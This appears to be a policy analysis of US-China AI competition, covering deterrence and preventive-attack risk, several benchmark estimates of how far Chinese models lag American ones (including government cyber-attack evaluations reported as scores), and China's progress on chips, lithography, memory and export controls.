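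The Soviet case is hard to dismiss, although two cases are limited evidence and AGI might seem more threatening than a handful of bombs. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union, a bitter enemy, even while the Soviets had no atomic weapons and could not have hit American cities in return. China today has hundreds of nuclear warheads, so attacking its AI programme would be far more dangerous than either of the attacks that Washington rejected.

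### Nobody may see the moment coming

To attack preventively, a state has to know that its rival is about to pull away but hasn't yet done so. Intelligence agencies were bad at judging this kind of timing even for atomic bombs. In July 1949 the CIA thought the first Soviet test would most likely come in mid-1953, but it came in August 1949. In August 1964 American intelligence expected China's first test some time after the end of the year, but it came that October.

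AI progress would be harder to time than a nuclear programme. A nuclear programme needs reactors or enrichment plants that do little else, and it ends with an explosion that instruments can detect from thousands of kilometres away. A data centre that trains a superintelligence might look the same as one that answers customers' questions. Mazarr expects superintelligence to come through many small steps, and to arrive in some fields years before others, so that no single moment would let one country dominate the other. This corresponds to the six-year decline in the algebra, in which fighting is never worthwhile.

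IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* expects China to follow American AI closely and doubts that American laboratories can keep their progress secret. But it notes that influential people in China are more likely than Americans to doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. If the doubters are wrong, China could fail to recognize an American breakthrough until it was too late to respond.

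This uncertainty makes a deliberate, well-timed attack less likely but could make one by mistake more likely. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, so both sides may think they are stronger and go to war expecting to win. Mazarr warns that under MAIM each government would study the other's laboratories with near-paranoia, and calls the likely result a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

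Sarah Kreps, a contributor to the RAND and Penn collection, thinks the long, murky period before AGI is the most dangerous one, and that a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage disagrees in the next chapter, because companies and governments in a hurry cut corners on safety. Openness might not always help either. Rendall and colleagues think war would be especially likely if a country could clearly see that its rival's AIs had begun to improve themselves very quickly. A country that couldn't see this might wait, or it might look for other clues and read too much into a new export rule, a sudden silence from a laboratory, or an unusual number of ships near Taiwan.

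## How far behind China is, and whether the gap is closing

Published estimates put China's best AI models two to eight months behind America's, though some sources give the gap as a percentage instead. Much of the disagreement comes from which tests the sources use and how they calculate the gap.

### Matching scores to dates

The most common way to measure the gap is to find when American models reached the test score of the best Chinese model. Epoch AI does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model and finds the last date on which the best American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, China's lag averaged seven months. It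 peaked at 14 months in May 2024, just as a Chinese model passed GPT-4 for the first time, and never fell below four months.

Kimi K3 came close to that minimum. Epoch AI scored it at 157.3 as of the start of September 2026. American models first beat that score by more than a point on 5 March, with GPT-5.4 Pro, so by the same rule K3 was a little over four months behind when Moonshot unveiled it on 16 July.

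*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), a newer count, finds a still smaller gap. It uses the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, and measures from the day each model's weights became public. By this count, K3 was 95 days behind. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, matching a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached at the start of September.

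By 3 December, 29 days later, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, though the model itself had not changed. The lag grows by a day every day until the next Chinese release cuts it, so a figure from release day shows it at its smallest. Epoch AI's average of seven months includes the time between releases, which is one reason it is so much longer.

### Tests that developers haven't seen

Developers know what is in the public tests and can train their models, deliberately or not, to do well on them. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) therefore keeps some of its tests private. In April 2026 it ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the best Chinese model it had evaluated, through nine tests in five subjects. The results were uneven, as six of the nine tests show.

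| Test | Subject | Kept from developers? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | No | 97% | 100% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | No | 90% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Programming | No | 74% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | Mostly | 46% | 79% |
| PortBench | Programming | Yes | 44% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | No | 32% | 71% |

The two programming tests make the most useful comparison. DeepSeek was seven percentage points behind on the public test and 34 behind on the private one. Whether a test is public can't fully explain DeepSeek's results, though, because it also did badly on CAISI's hacking test, which used challenges that were already public.

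To combine the results, CAISI gives each model an ability score and each question a difficulty score, and assumes that the chance of a right answer depends only on the difference between them. Each extra 200 points of ability triples the odds of a right answer. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 13 times DeepSeek's. On a question that DeepSeek would get right half the time, GPT-5.5 would be right about 93% of the time.

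DeepSeek's own test results suggested that V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old.

Critics suspect that CAISI, which is part of the US government, picked tests on which DeepSeek would look bad. CAISI replies that it committed to the whole set of tests before seeing any results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly.

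That is a good answer to the charge of cherry-picking, but it doesn't settle how much each test should count. CAISI gives the five subjects equal weight. It used only one test each for hacking and abstract reasoning, so two of DeepSeek's worst results made up two-fifths of V4 Pro's evaluation. CAISI also had to estimate the hacking score from a subset of the questions. Another equally sensible weighting could well produce a lag shorter than eight months. Token limits on each task could also bias the results, since they can cut off a model that reasons at length.

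The broad pattern is harder to dismiss because an earlier test also showed it. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, the model scored 89.3 on a test of general knowledge, against 89.8 for GPT-5, but only 40 on a hacking test where GPT-5 scored 73.5. Yu Xiaohui, a former president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, also thinks Chinese models are broadly comparable to American ones in basic abilities but weaker in demanding reasoning and in using tools, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

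### What the hacking tests found

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tracked the cyber skills of leading models since 2023. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025.

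The measured gap depends on how long the task is. Clark reports in *Import AI 465* that on 70 tests of narrow skills, GLM-5.2 performed most like Claude Opus 4.6, released 4.3 months earlier. On a simulated attack that combines many such skills, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than a model released seven months before it that was not the best even then.

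The British and American institutes then tested Kimi K3 together, using a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The two best American models in earlier testing had completed it in six and seven of ten.

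K3 also had to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. It scored 32%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never ran its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the American models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The institutes call these results preliminary and don't estimate the lag in months. They switched off the American models' safeguards, so the tests measure what those models can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get them to do. K3 had no safeguards that stopped it from helping.

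Clark suspects that Moonshot tuned K3 to score highly on well-known tests at some cost to its general ability. Clark's company, Anthropic, competes with Moonshot, but the hacking results also support this suspicion. K3 was a little over four months behind on Epoch AI's broad index, but far behind on long tasks that few developers would have trained their models to do.

### Why 3% doesn't mean nearly level

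Stanford's *AI Index Report 2026* called the gap between the best American and Chinese models "effectively closed", with the American model 2.7% ahead in March. The 2025 edition took the equivalent figure from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The site turns these votes into ratings like chess ratings. If the 2026 figure uses the same kind of rating, with top models at around 1,500, a 2.7% lead is about 40 points, and the American model would win about 56% of votes between the two.

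That suggests ordinary users would notice little difference. But the percentage itself means very little, because the zero on such a scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would reduce the lead to 1.6% without any change in the votes.

Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company, publishes a similar-looking figure based on a different test, LiveBench, which scores models on questions, puzzles and tasks. The American lead averaged 10% to 15% over the year before, then fell to 9% in May and 6% in June 2026, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). It was 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, based on scores of 81.1 for DeepSeek and 83.4 for the best Anthropic model, according to 观察者网's *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026).

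The difference of 2.3 points is 2.8% of the higher score. DeepSeek fell 18.9 points short of full marks and the Anthropic model 16.6, so DeepSeek's shortfall was about 14% larger. Neither percentage shows how long China would need to catch up. Percentage gaps also tend to shrink as models approach full marks. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 95% or more on each of CAISI's three mathematics tests, which left little room for a gap.

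### Chinese models and open-weight models

Several of these estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, but people often quote them as comparisons of China and America. The two comparisons are similar for most purposes, because most leading Chinese models have open weights and the best American ones don't.

The best Chinese model can be somewhat closer to the American frontier than the best open-weight model, because Alibaba has usually not released the weights of its largest models, the Max series. On Epoch AI's scale, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max scored 153.6 in May 2026, when the best open-weight model, Kimi K2.6, had 151.

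The measured gap also depends on which release date is used. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, according to The Next Web, 12 days before anyone could download the weights. By the earlier date, the model was 52 days behind, instead of the 64 days measured to when the weights became available.

China is ahead of America in open-weight models. Raschka found that the best American one in December, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the best closed models, about three months further behind than China's K3.1 Pro. A company that will only use a model it can run itself would currently get the best one from China.

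### Cost, and models nobody can buy

CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap is based on the best models, regardless of cost. CAISI also looked for an American model about as capable and as cheap as DeepSeek V4 Pro, and found only GPT-5.4 mini. DeepSeek scored 800 on CAISI's scale and GPT-5.4 mini scored 749. DeepSeek cost less on five of seven tests, and the difference ranged from 53% less to 41% more. China had roughly caught up in these cheaper models, which many factories and offices will buy.

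Epoch AI warns, however, that estimates based on public models may understate the gap, because leading closed laboratories don't always release their best models. Chinese companies could be holding models back as well, but they have less computing power to spare for models they don't sell.

### Turning points into months

The same Epoch AI study found that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models were eight points behind the closed frontier. That is about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in September 2024. At that rate, an eight-point gap is a lag of about seven months, but Epoch AI reports a lag of only four.

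The main reason is a generous rule for deciding when one model has caught up with another. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculates them many times, each time with a different random selection of the test results. An open-weight model counts as having caught up if it beats an older closed model in at least 5% of these recalculations, so it can be credited with matching a closed model that is probably better.

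Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151 when it came out on 20 April 2026. The frontier had passed that score on 18 November 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.1, so by the scores alone the lag is five months. But the margins of error on the two scores overlap. If K2.6 counts as level with Gemini 3 Pro, the lag is 4.3 months, measured from 11 December, when a better model replaced Gemini at the top.

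Epoch AI says its average would be six months if an open-weight model had to have the higher score. Part of the remaining month probably arises because a straight line of 14 points a year assumes that the frontier rises a little every day, whereas it stays flat for weeks and then leaps with a new release. The models were probably six or seven months apart. The four-month figure measures only how recent a closed model has to be before the tests clearly show it is better.

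### The same lag can hide a growing gap

A lag in months also says nothing about how much better the leading model is. That depends on how fast the frontier is moving.

| Pace of the frontier | Gap in ability if China is seven months behind |
|---|---|
| 6 points a year (before reasoning models) | 3.5 points |
| 14 points a year (since September 2024) | 8.2 points |
| 28 points a year (if the pace doubled again) | 16.3 points |

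Because the frontier has sped up, the gap in ability would already have more than doubled if China had stayed seven months behind. To keep the gap constant as the frontier speeds up, China has to shorten its lag.

The gap in months shows how soon China can expect to have what America has today, so it matters most to people who expect AI to spread gradually. The difference in ability on a particular day matters most for a contest that takes place on that day, such as an attack on a network and its defence.

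### Has the gap been closing?

The methods differ so much that trends can be judged safely only by comparing each measure with its own past. The gap measured by Bloomberg Intelligence fell sharply during 2026, and UK AISI's narrowed by two or three months. CAISI's trend lines, which run to April, show the American frontier leading by roughly eight months, with no sign that the lead had shrunk. Epoch AI's gap for open-weight models widened slightly, from an average of three months between 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026.

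Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro came out after the CAISI and Epoch AI studies, and are the best evidence that China has gained since. But part of the gain came because the top American score had stopped rising when K3 came out. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 on Epoch AI's index in June, and no American model had beaten it by mid-August. On the trend of 14 points a year, the top score should have risen two points by then.

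Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, estimates that China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and is now two to three months behind. Raschka's count supports the second figure, at least for public tests around the time of a release. Nobody has yet published a lag in months for K3 or K3.1 Pro based on private tests, on which earlier Chinese models fell further behind. For now, the lag seems to be about three months on familiar tasks and perhaps six on unfamiliar ones.

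### OpenAI's pretraining record

In November 2026 OpenAI published evidence that the frontier may soon advance much faster. It tested 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code. The test measured pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts unfamiliar text at the end of the first stage of training.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the record for METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. They found that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since February, seven times as fast.

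The record covers only OpenAI's models, so it can't show whether Chinese laboratories have kept up. But suppose a Chinese laboratory was seven months behind OpenAI in February and continued at the old pace while OpenAI moved at the new one. By November its lag would have grown only to just under nine months, but the difference in loss between the two would have grown nearly ninefold. Measuring the lag only in months would therefore miss most of the change.

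There are good reasons not to read the record that way yet. Loss doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning, the later training by trial and error. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of this gain came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026) adds Anthropic's own loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and calls loss an excellent research tool, but sees drawbacks in using it to set limits on AI.

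Neither Epoch AI's index of test scores nor a similar one called MCI shows the break that appears in OpenAI's loss, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. The limits of the tests may be another reason. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that public models are quickly getting better at the skills AI research needs, and that those skills are getting harder to measure.

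On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep fall is mostly OpenAI catching up, and it should level off. A few more models would show which explanation is right. For now, the record is a reason to expect that the gap in ability could widen quickly, but it doesn't show that it has.

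OpenAI's published figures, which Beijing can also read, do show how little outsiders normally know. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that publishing them "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

### Could China slip to nine months?

Reports from late November suggest that Chinese laboratories are having difficulty developing new models. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, that month, but the release could slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). One source blamed the delay partly on American companies' better defences against distillation. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to lengthen from six months to a year or more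 if it loses all access to computing power abroad, which a US rule has restricted since 19 November.

Ahmed (2026) warns in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. That estimate is a forecast, and the news about Z.ai and Moonshot comes from anonymous sources. Z.ai also managed to release GLM-5.4 on 23 November, a smaller model that it says performs as well as models three or four times its size.

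K3 and K3.1 Pro both came out before the new rule, so their success doesn't refute the forecast. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides China's AI abilities into those it has developed at home and those it derives from America, through distillation, smuggled chips and other means. Today's lag reflects both, so it is a poor guide to what the lag would be if Washington cut off the American part, or if American laboratories slowed down and left less to copy.

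Longer gaps between releases could produce a nine-month lag even if new Chinese models were still as close to the best US models when they came out. Suppose Moonshot were China's only developer and each of its major models arrived two months behind, as K3.1 Pro did. With a release every six months, the lag would grow from two months to eight before each new model, and average five. With a release every twelve months, it would grow to 14 and average eight. In reality, models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai would fill some of the gaps, unless the same restrictions delayed them too.

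A nine-month lag would be only two months longer than China's average between 2023 and 2025. But at the present pace of 14 points a year, it would mean a capability gap of about 10.5 points, twice the gap between Kimi K3 and the best American model in July.

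## Whether China can make enough advanced chips by 2036

Chinese laboratories have relied heavily on American chips that they bought, smuggled or rented abroad. As Washington closes those routes, the laboratories will depend more on chips made in China. How many chips would be enough depends on China's aim, since matching American laboratories at the frontier would take far more than running good models throughout its own economy.

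Once chips are designed, fabricated and packaged, software has to get thousands of them working together. China's worst shortages are of fast memory and the machines that print circuits onto chips.

### Huawei's designs

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series. Epoch AI calculates that this year's model, the Ascend 950, has about half the computing power of Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, and about a seventh that of Nvidia's current B300. Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba also design AI chips, but Huawei accounts for roughly 80% of the computing power that China produces.

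Huawei will launch two versions of its next chip, the Ascend 960, in the first and third quarters of 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). The training version will come three quarters earlier than planned, according to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026), but Huawei admits that it can't make enough chips to meet demand.

### Why older machines waste silicon

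SMIC, China's leading foundry, makes most of Huawei's new processors. To make a chip, a lithography machine uses light to project a pattern from a mask onto a disc of silicon, called a wafer, and the factory etches the pattern into it. The best machines use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV). Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and the Netherlands has blocked their sale to China since 2019. SMIC instead uses immersion machines, which shine deep ultraviolet light (DUV) through a layer of water to sharpen the image.

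DUV light has a wavelength of 193 nanometres, against 13.5 for EUV, so it can't print the finest lines close together in a single exposure. SMIC instead uses multipatterning, which prints some of the lines with one mask and then more lines between them with another. A layer that needs three exposures takes three times as much machine time, so the factory needs more machines for the same output. If the second pattern lands a few nanometres out of place, lines can touch and ruin the chip.

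If each step in the factory leaves 99.5% of chips undamaged, about 61% will still work after 100 steps, and only 37% after 200. The share that work is called the yield. A low yield raises the cost of each good chip because the factory also pays to process the bad ones.

Defects ruin a greater share of large chips, because each has more area in which a defect can land. In Epoch AI's example, a factory that gets a 70% yield on a 137-square-millimetre phone processor would get 12% on an 800-square-millimetre processor. At the same rate of defects, a standard wafer would provide about 19 good processors of the size Huawei used in 2025, or 62 of the smaller size in the Ascend 950. Real yields are higher because designers can switch off damaged parts of a chip. Huawei probably chose smaller processors to get more good ones from each wafer, even though each does less work.

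Multipatterning can't fully make up for the lack of EUV. SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half the 224 million that TSMC's process for Nvidia's newest chips fits.

### China's own lithography machines

To make more chips, SMIC needs more machines. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* reports that China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. Some Chinese factories can still buy an ASML model that is capable of making 7-nanometre chips, the generation SMIC now produces. (The number is a name for the generation and doesn't measure any part of the chip.)

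A state-backed company in Shanghai has begun making immersion DUV machines, according to The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools*. TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) reports that the company plans to build about five this year and 20 in 2027. ASML makes 130 a year, according to James's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026).

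Chinese foundries must also be willing to use the machines. In 2023 a Chinese executive told the Financial Times that "no chip manufacturer has ever dared to activate such a machine". SMIC has since begun testing one, but it is designed for 28-nanometre chips, several generations behind what Huawei needs.

China's EUV project is at a much earlier stage. *Made-in-China EUV machine targets AI chip output by 2028* (Pao, 2025) summarises a Reuters investigation of a prototype in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. The prototype produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. It contains parts salvaged from older ASML machines, and former ASML employees helped build it. A Shanghai start-up showed a 15-watt EUV light source in October 2026. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) puts it three to five years from mass production. Chip factories need about 250 watts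 or more, because a dim source takes too long to expose each wafer.

### Memory, packaging and software

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the fast memory stacked beside an AI processor. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before American controls on HBM took effect, and Epoch AI expects them to use up this supply in 2026. China's main memory maker, CXMT, devoted about 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025 and could reach 100,000 by the end of 2028. Until then Huawei has to ration HBM, so it fits one version of the Ascend 950 with HBM and the other with slower memory, which is better suited to processing a user's question than to generating the answer.

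Packaging is one of China's strengths, because its companies have packaged other firms' chips for decades. Huawei hopes to use this skill to compensate for the lack of EUV by stacking layers of circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding. The export controls don't cover most of the machines that bond the layers. Huawei says the method has already fitted 54% more transistors into each square millimetre of a phone chip.

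An AI chip is much harder to stack than a phone chip because it runs hotter and its larger layers are more likely to have defects, and both layers have to work. At the defect rate in the phone-chip example, about half of the stacks made from two phone-sized pieces would work, compared with about 1% of stacks made from two 800-square-millimetre pieces. Huawei doesn't plan a stacked Ascend until 2030, while Nvidia is expected to stack much denser circuits in 2028.

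Huawei partly makes up for weak chips by connecting many of them. It plans to ship systems of up to 8,192 chips this year, while Nvidia's standard rack connects 72. But distant chips in Huawei's system share congested links, so the software must keep most traffic between nearby chips. That software, CANN, is far less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run even with Huawei's engineers on hand, and went back to Nvidia's chips. CANN should improve as more Chinese laboratories use it and report problems.

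### What Huawei will make in 2026

Epoch AI estimates how many chips of each type Huawei produces, based on the memory available for them. Multiplying each number by that chip's computing power, measured in H100 equivalents, and adding the results gives Huawei's total computing power.

| Chip | Made in 2026 | Source of memory | H100s per chip | Total in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 0.51 | 380,000 |
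| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 0.79 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 0.51 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 0.51 | 40,000 |
| All Huawei | 1.5 million | | 0.59 | 880,000 |
| All Nvidia | 5.9 million | | 3.9 | 23 million |

Huawei therefore makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, but they provide only 3.8% as much computing power in total. If Huawei accounts for 80% of Chinese production, China's total is about 4.8% of Nvidia's.

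These figures are uncertain, especially those for smuggled memory. In Epoch AI's most favourable case for Huawei, its output is 6% of Nvidia's. If Huawei could use only the memory that probably comes from China, its output would be about 2% of Nvidia's. Comparing the chips' rated performance also overstates Huawei's position, because Nvidia's better software gets more work out of each chip.

Sales figures suggest the estimate may be a little high. A press report quoted in the online forum discussion *Chinese semiconductor thread II* says Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips this year. Spread over 1.5 million chips, that is $8,000 each, much less than the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes for a 950DT. Huawei might be making fewer chips than estimated, selling them more cheaply, or keeping many for its own data centres, but in each case it would still be far behind Nvidia.

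### Four years of export controls

The United States had restricted sales to particular Chinese companies before, but it imposed its first broad controls on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced AI chips and the machines for making advanced chips, according to *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export office. Nvidia responded with the H800, whose slower connections between chips kept it outside the limits. In October 2023 the bureau rewrote the limits to cover the H800 as well. Nvidia then designed the H20, with much less computing power but fast memory. In December 2024 another rule from the bureau added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more kinds of chipmaking machine, and extended American controls to some equipment made in other countries.

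Donald Trump's government has tightened and loosened the rules. In April 2025 it began requiring a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chip in China, which led to a multibillion-dollar charge for the company. It relented in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from those sales. That December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the far more powerful H200 in return for a 25% share. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the licensing policy in January. The H200 decision has had little effect so far because Beijing has held back Chinese buyers.

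The government has also been inconsistent about sales outside China. A rule from Joe Biden's last days in office would have required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere, but in May 2025 Trump's officials said they would not enforce its new requirements. A year later they confirmed that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still needed licences, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. Chinese companies could still rent chips from foreign owners.

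The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. It treats remote access to powerful AI chips as an export and gives companies until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off their Chinese customers (AIAIAI.FYI, *SemiAnalysis*, 2026). *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule also requires licences for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion. SemiAnalysis has already counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled.

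Congress may go further. The House of Representatives has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would write limits on renting chips remotely into law. Another bill, the MATCH Act, would block ASML's remaining sales to China of a DUV machine that can make 7-nanometre chips. Neither bill had become law by early December.

### How China gets round the controls

Smuggled and rented chips probably provide almost half of China's AI computing power, according to Grunewald (2026) in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company with close ties to China, bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese firms. American officials are investigating whether it also smuggled chips into China.

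Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. If these were all H100s, each needing about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the power for servers and cooling, there would be about 1.1 million of them. That many H100s would have more computing power than all the chips Huawei will make in 2026.

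Huawei has also depended on evading US export controls to make its own chips. Epoch AI says that in 2024 Huawei obtained about $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers from TSMC through another company, Sophgo.

The rules on chipmaking machines have a different weakness, which is that they bar some DUV sales only to named Chinese companies. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, warns that other companies could keep buying in their place until Washington listed them too.

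### Have the controls helped Huawei?

Supporters of the controls credit them with much of the American lead in AI. McGuire and colleagues claim that the controls helped American companies get seven months ahead. They also claim that the decision to sell China more powerful chips could add two to three years' worth of growth to its domestic computing power in 2026 alone. China's lag did average seven months from 2023 to 2025, but nobody knows what it would have been without the controls. Huawei's unfilled orders are better evidence that the controls work, because they show that China wants more computing power than it can make.

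Opponents argue that the controls gave Huawei a protected market, because Chinese laboratories would otherwise have bought mostly from Nvidia, leaving Huawei with less money and fewer demanding customers to help it improve. Jin and colleagues cite earlier research that links the restrictions to greater Chinese self-reliance. For example, the memory maker YMTC got about half its chipmaking equipment from American suppliers before Washington restricted it in 2022, and is now moving towards factories with mostly Chinese machines, according to TrendForce.

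The argument that export controls help Chinese firms by protecting their home market seems weak for chips for the next few years. Huawei already has more orders than it can fill, so extra Nvidia chips would mostly add to China's computing power rather than take sales from Huawei. Beijing also protects Huawei, and could keep Nvidia out even if Washington lifted every control. The argument will get stronger once China has enough memory, because Huawei will then need customers to buy the extra chips it can make and help fix its software.

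Controls on chipmaking machines involve a harder choice for Washington, because they have probably slowed China's chipmaking this decade but also given its toolmakers a better chance in the next. Beijing was trying to build lithography machines long before 2022. It backed a new company to develop them in 2002 and made EUV a national goal in 2015. But Chinese foundries avoided domestic machines as long as they could buy from ASML. The controls gave the foundries a reason to test domestic machines and help improve them.

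### When China could have EUV

Forecasts of Chinese lithography seem to disagree wildly, partly because they predict different things.

| Forecaster | DUV | EUV | Assumption or basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| People close to the EUV project | – | First working chips in 2028 (official target) or 2030 (more realistic) | The prototype's remaining problems are soluble within a few years |
| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis | Fully Chinese machines by 2030 | "Pre-commercial" machines by 2030 | A public statement without a detailed method |
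| The bank UBS | Machines in high-volume production in 2028–2031 | Unlikely before 2036 | Patents suggest China is about where ASML was in 2004 |
| AI Futures Project | Large-scale 7-nanometre production in 2032–2038 | Large-scale 5-nanometre production in 2037–2044 | China takes about as long as ASML and its customers did |

Getting from a first working chip to a profitable factory can take many years. ASML shipped its first EUV demonstration machines in 2006, but its customers didn't begin commercial production with EUV until 2019. A Chinese machine could therefore make a few chips in 2030 and still be no use to Huawei for years.

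The AI Futures Project uses two methods to forecast when China will make 5-nanometre chips with EUV. The first assumes China will take as long as the industry did, which was 23 years from the start of commercial development in 1997 to 5-nanometre chips in 2020. This gives 2038 if China's effort began in 2015, or 2044 if it began in 2021. The second method compares China's 2025 prototype with the ASML machines it resembles, which date from 2006 to 2008. Those machines came 12 to 14 years before the industry made 5-nanometre chips with EUV, so China would do so between 2037 and 2039.

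By that second method, China would have to move only 9% to 27% faster than ASML to get there by 2036. It has some advantages. ASML tried xenon as the fuel for its light source before settling on tin, and China can skip that and other dead ends. It can also hire ASML's former employees, take apart its DUV machines, and use AI to write software and run simulations. The state is willing to pay for years of losses.

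Other differences would slow China down. ASML worked with the world's best chipmakers and with suppliers that already led their fields, such as Zeiss in optics. China has to develop many of its own suppliers at the same time as the machine, and a delay in one part can hold up the whole project. It has barely begun research on the light-sensitive coatings that EUV needs. Commercial EUV production by 2036 is possible but unlikely, and if China achieved it, it would start with a few machines while ASML's customers had hundreds.

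### How many chips China could make after 2026

Without EUV, China can still make many more chips than it does now. But Huawei's output may not grow much at first, because it will have used up its foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI estimates that with only Chinese HBM, Huawei's 2028 output would have the computing power of just under 1 million H100s, about 1% of Nvidia's output. This assumes that CXMT expands on schedule, that Huawei gets about two-thirds of its HBM, and that Nvidia's own supply keeps growing. Smuggling HBM or making chips with slower memory would raise the figure. But even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as it could get at home, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

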